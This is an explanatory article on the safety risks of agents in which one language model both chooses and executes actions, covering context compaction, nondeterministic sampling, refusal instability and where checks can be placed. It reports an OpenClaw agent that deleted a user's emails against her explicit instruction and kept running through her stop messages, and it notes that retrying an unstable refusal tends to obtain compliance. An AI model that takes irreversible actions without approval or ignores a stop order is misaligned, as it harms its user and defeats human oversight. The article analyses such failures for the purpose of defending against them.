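# Safety risks when one language model both decides on and executes actions in a loop

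## How a language model agent decides and acts in one loop

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks on a computer. The user states a goal, and the agent searches files, runs commands or sends messages until the model produces a final answer. In the most common design, one model both chooses and issues each action in a loop, with little or nothing between the choice and its effect. This design is cheap to build and handles unexpected situations well, but a wrong choice can delete data, make a payment or send an email before any person has seen it. How often that happens depends on random variation in the model's output, how much text the model can read at once, and how its behaviour shifts over a long session.

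### The inbox incident of February 2026

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was sorting her email. OpenClaw is an open-source program that people install on their own machines and connect to their mail, calendars and chat apps. Hers ran on a Mac mini, and she gave it orders from her phone. She had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by early March her post about the episode had close to 10 million views and a speaker had discussed the episode on the main stage of Mobile World Congress in Barcelona.

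The best record of the events is a screenshot that Yue posted, which the programmer Willison (2026) described on his weblog alongside her explanation. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile the chat filled with the commands the agent was running. One searched the inbox for up to 20 messages. Another included a comment describing a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, and a further comment read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". None of her messages stopped the run. Yue went to the Mac mini and killed all the processes by hand, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

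The cause is less certain than the sequence of events because it rests on Yue's own reconstruction. She had used the same workflow for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, where the agent waited for her approval as asked. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens the session's history, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. This fits how such software works, but the screenshot cannot confirm it because it shows the agent's commands and not the text the model was reading. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents the explanation as her belief. Before the incident, Yue had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, but she thought she might have missed one. A leftover instruction could also have pushed the agent to act without her approval.

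The agent's own account does not establish whether Yue's instruction was still in its context during the deletions. Landymore reported in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. Taken literally, this reply contradicts the compaction explanation. But Yue's question had just reminded the model of the instruction, and a language model can produce a fitting apology either way.

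Reports differ on how many emails Yue lost. In that same apology, the agent wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* also gives hundreds. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, put the number at over 200, while IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* gives thousands. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told the Barcelona audience that the agent had deleted the "entire inbox". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) has the most cautious wording, that the agent "attempted to delete emails". "Hundreds" is probably the best figure available, though it comes from the agent itself and some of those emails were archived, not trashed.

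### One pass through the loop

OpenClaw and most other agents run on the same basic cycle, the agent loop. Two parts take part in it. One is the language model, which reads text and produces text. The other is the harness, the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs the operations it requests and manages its memory. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

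1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read on this pass. It contains standing instructions from the developer, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the history of the session so far.
2. The model reads the context and produces output. The output is either a message for the user, which ends the run, or a tool call, meaning a structured request such as "run this command" or "delete this email".
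3. The harness turns the tool call into a real operation and runs it.
4. The harness appends the call and its result to the context and sends the whole text back to the model.

A worked example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a kit with which developers build agents on the company's Claude models, starts from a request to fix failing software tests. On the first pass the model calls a command to run the tests and gets three failures back. On the second it reads two files. On the third it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and this time they pass. On the fourth it makes no tool call and reports that the bug is gone, so the loop ends. Nobody had told the harness in advance that the job would take four passes or which files mattered. (Terms vary here: Anthropic calls each round trip a turn, while OpenAI uses "turn" for everything between the user's message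 and the final reply.)

The cycle takes two lines of notation. Let C_t be the context at step t, a_t the action the model issues and r_t the result that comes back. Then

a_t ~ π(a | C_t)

C_(t+1) = C_t + (a_t, r_t)

In the first line, the model assigns a probability to every possible action given the context, and the system samples one action from that distribution. In the second, the system appends the action and its result to the old context to form the next one. Because a_t is sampled, the same context can lead to different actions.

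C_t is also the model's only source of information about the current session. Bolin points out that Codex keeps its requests stateless, meaning the server holds no running conversation and the harness resends the entire history on every pass. The model retains what it learned in training, but a user's instruction from an hour ago can influence the next draw only if its text is still in C_t.

The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Earlier work had mostly treated reasoning and acting separately, with some systems prompting a model to reason in words and others using one to pick actions. *ReAct* had a single model alternate between the two by enlarging its set of possible actions to include any piece of language. These new actions, called thoughts, do not affect the outside world and only add text to the context, which can guide later steps. The model writes a thought,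 issues an action, reads the resulting observation and continues. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still describes this as a canonical control loop.

### Why long sessions outgrow the context window

The second line of the notation means that the context only ever grows. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can read at once. The window is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and both the input and the model's own output count towards it.

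The user's messages are usually a small part of the context. Developer instructions and tool descriptions take up a roughly fixed amount of space. Tool results cause much of the growth, since one large file or one command with long output can add thousands of tokens in a single pass. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in response to one request. An agent that sorts email has to read at least part of each message, so the length of its history depends on the size of the inbox, and a mailbox with many years of email can fill the context window before the job is half done.

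When the context approaches the limit, the harness replaces the older part of the history with a shorter version, usually a model-written summary. This is called compaction.

On Yue's account, this is why she learned so little from weeks of success with the toy inbox. The small inbox did not fill the context window, so her instruction stayed there word for word and the agent obeyed it. The test sessions never reached compaction, so they could not show what the agent would do afterward. Any trial much shorter than the real job has the same gap, even if it is repeated many times.

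### What it means for one model to decide and execute

A language model only produces text, and the harness, the software around the model, executes the actions that the text specifies. Safety depends on whether any part of the harness can block an action.

Engineers can mark a commit point for each action, the moment when the action changes the outside world. For trashing an email, this is when the mail service accepts the command. When one model both decides and executes, no separate component has to agree before the commit point. The harness checks that the tool call has a valid form and then carries it out. It does not check whether the action is wise, whether the user has approved it or whether it conflicts with an earlier instruction. Any such checks happen inside the model, as part of the same process that produced the action.

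A rule such as "ask me before you delete anything" can therefore be written either in the prompt or in the harness's code. In the prompt, it is part of C_t and makes a good model much less likely to issue a delete command, but it works only if the model reads and follows it. In code, the rule is a check that the harness runs on every proposed action, blocking any delete command that lacks a recorded approval. The check is not part of the context, so compaction cannot remove it, and its result does not depend on what the context contains.

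OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) drew this distinction before Yue's incident. The version in place on 22 February called guardrails in the system prompt "soft guidance only" and said that hard enforcement comes from tool policy, command approvals, sandboxing (running a program in a closed-off environment that limits what it can reach) and lists of permitted senders. By default, sandboxing was off and commands on the host machine needed no approval. Yue's instruction was soft guidance. Her screenshot shows one command following another, which is what those defaults would produce, but it does not reveal her actual settings.

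The harness could have enforced her rule. OpenClaw has a command approval setting whose values include "off", under which the harness never prompts the user, and "always". The screenshot labels the agent's mail commands as "Exec", the tool this setting governs, so "always" should have held each command until she answered. It would also have held every harmless inbox search, which would mean many interruptions on a large mailbox.

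Rules in code cover only what someone thought to write down. Codex runs its own command tool inside a sandbox, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not extend to tools from outside providers, which have to enforce their own guardrails. Rules that require judgement are also hard to write in code. "Delete nothing without approval" is easy to program, but a user who wants the agent to "keep anything that looks important" has to rely on the model to interpret that sentence. Many systems therefore combine rules in code with instructions in the prompt. Codex describes the sandbox in the prompt, with instructions on when to ask for permission, so that the model is less likely to attempt what the code would block.

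### Where a person or a program could step in

The bare loop has no checks, but it has several natural places for them, and harness developers have built hooks at most of these. A hook is a fixed point where the harness pauses and runs the user's own code. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes a hook that runs before every tool call and can block it, and others around prompt assembly and compaction. Anthropic provides similar hooks, which run in the developer's own program rather than in the context window, so they don't depend on the model remembering or obeying them.

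| Point in the loop | What can step in | What happens if nobody sets anything up |
|---|---|---|
| While the harness assembles the context | The harness inserts a rule afresh on every pass | The rule stays wherever the user first typed it |
| After the tool call, before the harness runs it | A person approves the call, or code allows or blocks it | This varies by harness |
| While the tool runs | A sandbox or a restricted account limits what the call can reach | The call has whatever access the harness has |
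| After the result, before the next pass | A person cancels the run, or a limit on steps, time or spending ends it | The loop continues until the model stops calling tools or a default limit expires |
| During compaction | Code saves a copy of the full history | The model continues from the summary alone |

The second row matters most for actions that are hard to undo, because it comes just before the commit point. The two products have very different defaults here. Anthropic's kit requests permission to use any tool the developer has not approved in advance, and the harness denies the call if the developer has provided no way to answer the request. OpenClaw by default runs commands on the host machine without asking, which its developers call an intentional choice for users who trust their own setup and "not a vulnerability by itself". Whether the model both decides on and executes an action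 without a check therefore depends partly on configuration. The same model in the same loop may have every action checked or none, and anyone reading about an agent failure should find out which applied.

The default limits on a run are loose in both products. Anthropic sets no limit on the number of passes or on spending unless the developer adds one, though it recommends a budget for agents in production. The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives a default time limit of 48 hours per run. Yue's four messages took three minutes. A 48-hour limit protects against a program that hangs, but not against one that quickly takes the wrong actions.

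Outside code has the least control during compaction. OpenClaw's compaction hooks let such code observe the process but not rewrite or block the summary. A developer who wants to be sure that an instruction survives has to intervene at another point in the loop.

### Why developers chose this design

Much of the bare loop's appeal, despite its risks, was already visible in the first experiments. Yao and colleagues gave an existing model, Google's PaLM-540B, one or two worked examples of a task without changing the model itself. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of methods trained on thousands of examples or more. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the margin was 10 points. People needed little skill to prepare the examples, since they only had to solve a task and type their thoughts next to their actions. Yao and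 colleagues listed being "intuitive and easy to design" among the method's advantages.

The loop's other main appeal is that it lets the model adapt. Each result goes back into the context before the next choice, so the model can respond to what it finds. If a file is missing, it can look elsewhere, and if a test fails in an unexpected way, it can read the error message. A system that fixes its whole plan before the first action is less able to adapt. The developer writes a set of tools and a page of instructions and leaves the rest to the model, rather than having to foresee each case as in conventional software. Hu and colleagues say that prompting a ready-made model suits quick prototypes and newly introduced tools because it is flexible and costs little to deploy.

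Better models have strengthened the case for having one model decide and act in a loop. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop" and reports that the field is converging on this arrangement. It expects models to need less and less human structure as they become more capable, and its standing advice to developers is to "do the simplest thing that works". This advice seems sound for getting tasks done. A check that refuses one action in a thousand adds nothing to the success rate on the other 999, takes engineering time and interrupts the user, so a team that measures only completed tasks will tend to leave it out.

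An early study by Yao and colleagues also found weaknesses. They examined 50 failed attempts on a question-answering test by hand and attributed 47 per cent to faulty reasoning, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Hu and colleagues add that loops driven by prompting alone are slow and become less stable on long tasks. Developers have since trained models specifically to use tools, which helps reliability, but this training changes π, not the loop around it.

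In 2022 such failures did very little harm. The question-answering agent could only search Wikipedia, find a phrase on a page, and give an answer. None of these actions could alter anything, and the other tasks took place in a game and a mock shop. Yao and colleagues could reasonably present human control as a strength of their method, because a person could read the model's thoughts and edit them partway through a run. OpenClaw uses essentially the same loop, but its tools include a shell that can run arbitrary commands on the owner's machine, and it keeps working while the owner is away.

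## Why the same agent acts differently on the same task

Two runs of the same agent can start from the same instruction and files and still end differently. Some of this variation is deliberate, because developers have the model sample each action at random from a probability distribution. The rest comes from arithmetic on the server, where results change slightly with the amount of traffic. A tester sees only a few of the possible runs and may miss a rare bad action.

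### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes an action one token at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the system favours high scores. Suppose an agent sorting email has two plausible next tokens, "archive" with a score of 5 and "trash" with a score of 3. At T = 1 the chance of "trash" is about 12 per cent. At T = 0.5 it falls to about 2 per cent. At T = 0 the system always takes the token with the highest score (greedy decoding). One token can determine the whole action, because after "trash" the model fills in the rest of the command and the harness runs it.

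Users of many recent models cannot choose greedy decoding. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, offer no temperature setting. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature the user sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

### Why temperature zero still varies

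A model can give different outputs for the same input even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

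The differences start with rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

Operations that add results in the order they arrive hardly occur when a model generates text, although many engineers blamed parallel hardware for changing the order of addition. A graphics chip runs thousands of calculations at once, so in these operations the order depends on which calculation finishes first. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the results matched exactly. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes these operations as uncommon in text generation and focuses on batching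 instead.

A server processes requests from many users in batches because this uses the chip more efficiently. The batch changes size as requests arrive and finish, and the software divides the work according to that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a row of four numbers from one request. If the request is alone in the batch, two processing units share the row and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four requests, each unit has whole rows to work on, so a single unit adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The two totals are equal in exact arithmetic, but their last digits can differ after rounding.

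Usually the difference has no effect, because the same token remains the most likely. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Once one token changes, the new token becomes part of the model's input, so the text that follows can change too. In an agent loop, the changed text may be a different command.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured how often server load changes a model's answers. They ran a model on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test under greedy decoding, varying only the load, and the answer changed on 33 problems, or 2.5 per cent. *DiFR* (2025) describes another cause in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few specialised parts of the network. The choice of parts can depend on what else is in the batch. One user's requests can therefore change what another user's agent does, even though no information passes between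 them.

### What deterministic inference costs

Engineers can remove this variation by making the order of additions the same for every batch, a property called batch invariance. With its own batch-invariant code, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers about Feynman. This code runs more slowly because no single order is fastest for every batch size. A test load that took 26 seconds on ordinary software took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

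Early in 2026, making output deterministic could still slow a busy service prohibitively. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed deterministic output. That request forced the whole batch onto slower code and cut total throughput by 56 per cent. In August, Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74 per cent from batch-invariant code. Their alternative keeps most of the fast code and pads each batch with dummy entries to a constant size, so the order of additions doesn't change. Its throughput was 15 to 324 per cent higher than that of the batch-invariant approach.

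By November, the slowdown from deterministic serving had nearly disappeared in some settings. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard modes. Their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long when tuned for each workload. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had already built batch-invariant code for training and serving its model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal.

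So speed is no longer a good general reason to avoid deterministic inference, but its guarantee holds only for one model on one hardware and software configuration. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude changes of chip or code version. Commercial services often mix several kinds of chip, as *DiFR* points out, and customers who use a model over the internet can run it deterministically only if the provider offers that mode. The input must also match exactly, and one new email or a different timestamp changes it.

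Inference can also be deterministic at temperatures above 0. Both of the 2026 systems can tie the random numbers used in sampling to the individual request, so a developer can sample at temperature 1 and still replay a run exactly, including one that went wrong.

### Same tools, different arguments

Variation in a model's text matters in practice if it changes what an agent does. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, 1,140 runs in total, at temperature 1.0. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which now have successors. Each agent had ten simulated tools for actions such as searching email and creating calendar events. The tools always returned the same output for the same input, so every difference between runs came from the model.

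Yagubyan measured tool sequence similarity and argument consistency. Tool sequence similarity compares the names of the tools that two runs called, in order. It is calculated by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, dividing by the length of the longer list and subtracting the result from 1. If one run searches email, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the contact lookup, the lists differ by one deletion out of three tools and the score is 0.67. Argument consistency compares the details that the two runs passed to the tools at the same step. It is the number of matching details divided by the number of distinct details across both calls. Two emails with the same recipient and subject but different body text share two of four distinct details, so they score 0.5.

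Averaged over all pairs of runs, tool sequence similarity was 0.87 and argument consistency was 0.69. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, but varied the arguments more. Vague requests such as "Get me ready for the investor call" lowered argument consistency to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. The clarity of the request had a larger effect than the choice of model, so a user who wants predictable behaviour may gain more from a precise request than from switching models.

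When two runs diverged, the first difference appeared within the first two steps 60 per cent of the time. Yagubyan suggests comparing the first two calls with a reference run as a low-effort alarm. In a long session, an early deviation also stays in the history and can shape later choices. But the tasks were short, averaging 1.9 tool calls for the easy ones and 3.0 for the hard ones, so the first two steps made up most of a typical run. The 60 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of where a run of several hundred steps would diverge, and an alarm that stops after step two would miss a deletion at step 200.

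### When the argument is the danger

Yagubyan calls variation in tool arguments "benign" because argument consistency had no significant correlation with correctness. An agent that searched for "budget" in one run and "budget report" in the next usually finished the task both times. Where tool sequences were most stable, with a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2 per cent of runs were correct, against 61.2 per cent elsewhere.

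The result does not carry over to destructive actions, because none of the ten tools could delete or overwrite anything. The only three that changed anything sent an email, created an event or created a note. A tool that deletes a folder might take the folder's path as its only argument. If one run passes a temporary folder and another passes the user's home folder, their tool sequence similarity is 1 because both called the same tool, and their argument consistency is 0. Two harmless searches with different wording would get the same scores, so neither measure distinguishes a dangerous difference from a harmless one. In the inbox incident, too, much of the danger lay in the argument, because the filter in a command to trash email determines which emails are trashed.

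The outcome of many ordinary business tasks also depends on the arguments an agent passes to its tools. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents in simulated airline customer service and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. An agent can make that mistake by calling the correct tool with the wrong amount. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 33 tasks in which an agent has to pass on an exact value, such as a signed web address or a login token, before it expires. Changing one character in a signed address is enough to make the request fail. The best of 38 models, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77 of 99 attempts. Some of the failures came from missed deadlines, so the score does not measure wrong arguments alone.

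An average over all tool-call arguments hides variation in the few that matter, such as paths, recipients and amounts. A developer could require an exact match or a person's approval for these, while tolerating variation in search terms and message wording.

### Variation in newer and larger models

More capable models are not necessarily more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task of two benchmarks, with the temperature set to 0 where possible. For a task with success rate p, they scored consistency as (2p − 1)², which gives 1 to a task that always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 to one that succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 to one that succeeds three times in five. All the models scored low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways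 to solve a problem. The agents chose similar kinds of action in each run but varied the order, so the stable sequences in Yagubyan's short tasks may not hold for longer work.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for models released later in 2026. It compares five runs per task on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs graded pass or fail, and on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks graded pass, partial or fail. The table shows the share of tasks whose grade changed between runs.

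| Model | Terminal-Bench (66 tasks) | Agents' Last Exam (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.4% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.4% | 18.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.3% | not tested |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.4% | not tested |

Opus 5.5 varied less than its predecessor on one benchmark and more on the other, but the margins of error are wide because there were so few tasks. The measure itself can also be unstable. For an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the grade changed on 25.3 per cent of 87 tasks in one round of repeats and on 46.0 per cent of 50 of those tasks in another. The Terminal-Bench runs also came from a public leaderboard, so the researchers did not control the harness or settings. The safest reading is that between a fifth and a half of hard tasks still change outcome across five runs of a strong model.

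These numbers measure how often agents succeed or fail at a task, not how often they take forbidden actions, which can be much rarer. The newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested broke the airline's rules markedly less often than older ones, though their success at the tasks remained erratic.

### Refusals that flip between runs

Refusals bear more directly on safety, because a refusal is a decision not to act. In *The Instability of Safety* (2026), Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Larsen counted a request as flipped when a model's five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label. On average, 7.8 per cent of requests flipped at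 temperature 0 and 19.4 per cent at temperature 1.

The percentages overstate how often a model switches between refusing and helping, since a move from refusal to partial help also counts. With all temperatures pooled, 24.9 per cent of requests flipped under the three labels, but 11.4 per cent did when Larsen merged partial help with refusal. The labelling model also gave identical text different labels, which accounted for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5 7B's 81 flips at temperature 0. Even so, much of the variation was real, since Qwen gave word-for-word identical answers at temperature 0 for only 17.6 per cent of requests.

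Answers to the same request changed mostly in borderline cases. Among requests to reproduce copyrighted text, 89.3 per cent were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 answers shared a label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. An agent may also face borderline cases when it applies a standing instruction. For example, "do not delete anything important" leaves more room for inconsistent decisions than "do not delete anything".

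A model that refuses a request inconsistently is more likely to comply over repeated attempts than its average refusal rate suggests. In Larsen's tests, among requests that a model had complied with at least once, the median number of attempts needed to get compliance was two. An agent loop that retries after a refusal repeats the request automatically, even if nobody is trying to break the model. However, Larsen tested chat answers rather than tool calls, and leaves open whether larger models change their answers as often. Newer studies of agent consistency measured task outcomes, so they do not settle this.

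### How a small chance per step adds up

Suppose that an agent has a chance p of taking a forbidden action at each step, and that the steps are independent. It gets through one step safely with probability 1 − p and through n steps with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one forbidden action is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent follows a rule 99.9 per cent of the time, and each step is independent, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

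| Chance per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |

To keep the risk of a 1,000-step session below 1 per cent, the chance per step has to be about one in 100,000.

In practice, the steps in a session share a context, so they are not independent. If compaction removes an instruction, the chance of a violation rises at every later step. A wrong action also stays in the history, where it can make the next one more likely, although an error message can prompt the model to correct itself. Violations therefore tend to cluster in particular sessions, a pattern that the inbox incident fits. Suppose that nine sessions in ten carry no risk and the tenth has a 1 per cent chance of a violation per step. The average is still 0.1 per cent per step, but only about 10 per cent of 1,000-step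 sessions contain a violation, compared with 63 per cent if steps were independent. Each of the risky sessions contains ten violations on average.

The risk can also vary within a session. Most steps of an email job only read messages and cannot delete anything. If 990 steps are harmless and ten carry a 10 per cent risk each, the average is again 0.1 per cent per step, and the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The simple formula gives nearly the same result, but it does not show that checking only those ten steps would remove all the risk.

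Whether or not the steps are independent, the expected number of forbidden actions is the average chance per step times the number of steps, and the chance of at least one forbidden action can never exceed that number. This gives a usable upper limit for short sessions when the chance per step is low. The 63 per cent figure illustrates how quickly risk can grow in long sessions, but it is not a forecast.

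### What 300 clean test runs can rule out

Because the same agent can act differently on each run, testing can only put an upper limit on its failure rate. Suppose a team runs an agent 300 times and sees no forbidden action. If the true failure rate per run is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p = 0.00994, so at 95 per cent confidence the team can rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same limit. An agent that passed this test could still fail about 100 times a day in a service that handles 10,000 sessions daily.

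Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Both of the recent consistency studies ran each task five times, and five runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 45 per cent for that task.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble the real work, which Yue's trials on her toy inbox did not. If 300 runs consist of 60 tasks repeated five times, and each task either always triggers the failure or never does, the team has only 60 independent observations, and the failure rate could be nearly 5 per cent. Sediqin and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose scores hardly changed between runs on most tasks but varied widely on a minority. A tester would usually learn more from adding tasks than from adding repeats, but some repeats are still needed to identify the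 tasks with unstable results.

### A deterministic agent can be wrong every time

For any individual action, lowering the temperature helps only if the model's most probable action is the right one. A deterministic agent that misreads an instruction will misread it on every run, while an agent that varies may sometimes get it right. Wang and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, and the best still failed 22 of 99 attempts. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be perfectly consistent while pursuing goals its user does not share.

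Variation is harmful because it makes an agent's behavior harder to test and predict. One passed test shows how a deterministic agent will always handle that input, but an agent that varies may pass once and fail on the next run. An engineer may also be unable to reproduce a failure seen the day before.

Making agents deterministic would improve predictability less than it might seem, because deployed agents rarely see the same input twice. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models succeed or fail depending on how the user phrases an equivalent request. A deterministic agent would respond to "clean up my inbox" the same way every time, but it might respond differently to "tidy my inbox." Instead of eliminating all variation, developers can restrict it where it would do damage, for example by checking a plan's format before any tool runs. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*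 (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes another way to do this, which is to let runs vary up to a fixed exit check.

Exact replay would be most useful after an incident. If Yue's agent had run on deterministic software that saved every context, an investigator could have replayed the step that issued the first deletion, then put her instruction back into the context and run the step again. A change in the action would have been good evidence that compaction caused the deletion. On an ordinary server, the investigator would have to run the step many times with and without the instruction and compare how often the agent deletes.

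## What context compaction removes and what agents do afterwards

The shorter text left after compaction usually includes the goal and the progress so far, but it often omits standing instructions, the rules that should hold for the whole session. In two experiments from 2026, agents that had obeyed a rule began to break it after compaction. Longer and more realistic tests confirm that rules disappear, but they do not establish how often agents then break them.

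### The compaction algorithm

A harness compacts the history when it reaches a set fraction of the context window. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, express this as an inequality. With |C_t| for the length of the context in tokens, L for the size of the window and α for the fraction, the procedure is:

1. After a pass through the loop, the harness checks whether |C_t| ≥ αL.
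2. If so, it adds a request for a summary to the context. A model, usually the one doing the task, reads the history and writes the summary.
3. The harness removes the old history from the context and puts the summary in its place. Some harnesses also keep the latest messages word for word.
4. The loop continues, and the model chooses its next action from the summary and whatever else the harness kept.

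If compaction starts when the window is 90 per cent full (α = 0.9), a 200,000-token window reaches that point at 180,000 tokens. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger at 90 to 95 per cent of the window. *Compaction*, the documentation for a testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives a default of 90 per cent. Other products use a fixed number of tokens, such as the 150,000 in Anthropic's *Compaction*.

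An example in Anthropic's *Context editing* reduces a history of nearly 100,000 tokens and more than 50 exchanges to a summary of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. By default, OpenClaw also keeps about 20,000 tokens of recent messages alongside the summary, but this doesn't protect what the user typed at the start of the conversation.

By default, nobody reviews the summary before the agent acts on it. OpenAI describes a server that compacts the context partway through a response, then continues generating. Anthropic offers a setting that pauses after compaction, but it is off unless the developer turns it on.

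The summariser also has to choose what to keep without seeing the next request, because the harness commits to the summary before that request arrives (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). In an email session, the next step might be another search, where a rule about deletion is irrelevant, or a deletion, where it matters. After compaction, the agent has little indication that a rule is missing. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) notes that Pi, a harness whose summarising prompt OpenClaw uses, opens each compacted context with a sentence explaining that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. The sentence does not list what the summary left out, so the agent has no particular reason to look for it.

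### Summarising, keeping recent turns and clearing tool results

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, summarise their history by default to shorten it. Harnesses can also shorten a history by deleting parts of it under a fixed rule, which needs no model. The method largely determines what happens to an instruction in the user's first message.

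| Method | What stays in the context | What happens to a rule in the first message |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summarising | A new text by the model, sometimes with recent messages | It survives only if the model writes it into the summary |
| Keeping recent turns only | The latest messages, word for word | It disappears once it is older than the cut-off, unless the harness exempts it |
| Clearing old tool results | All messages and tool calls, with placeholders for old results | It stays word for word |

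Of these methods, keeping only recent turns is the most dangerous when a rule was given early. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) compared four compaction strategies and found the highest violation rate with this one, at 38 per cent, against 26 per cent for summarising. A variant that also kept the oldest turn produced no violations, because that turn contained the rule. UK AISI describes a trimming method that always keeps the system prompt and the original input, so the danger depends on how trimming is implemented.

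Clearing old tool results can free a lot of space in an email agent's context, because the text of the emails makes up most of its history. Anthropic starts clearing at 100,000 tokens by default, keeps the three latest tool results and replaces older ones with a placeholder. The user's messages stay in place. But a rule the agent read in a file, such as a company policy, is also a tool result and is cleared with the others. The context also still fills up eventually, because the tool calls and the model's own messages keep accumulating. Salle and colleagues therefore tested clearing together with summarising, and found task scores close to those with summarising alone.

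### Why a summary keeps the goal and drops the prohibition

Summaries can omit prohibitions partly because of how they are requested. In Anthropic's default prompt for server-side compaction, the stated purpose is "continuity" and the requested contents are "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", with no mention of rules or constraints. A model can follow this prompt faithfully and write a good handover note that contains no prohibitions.

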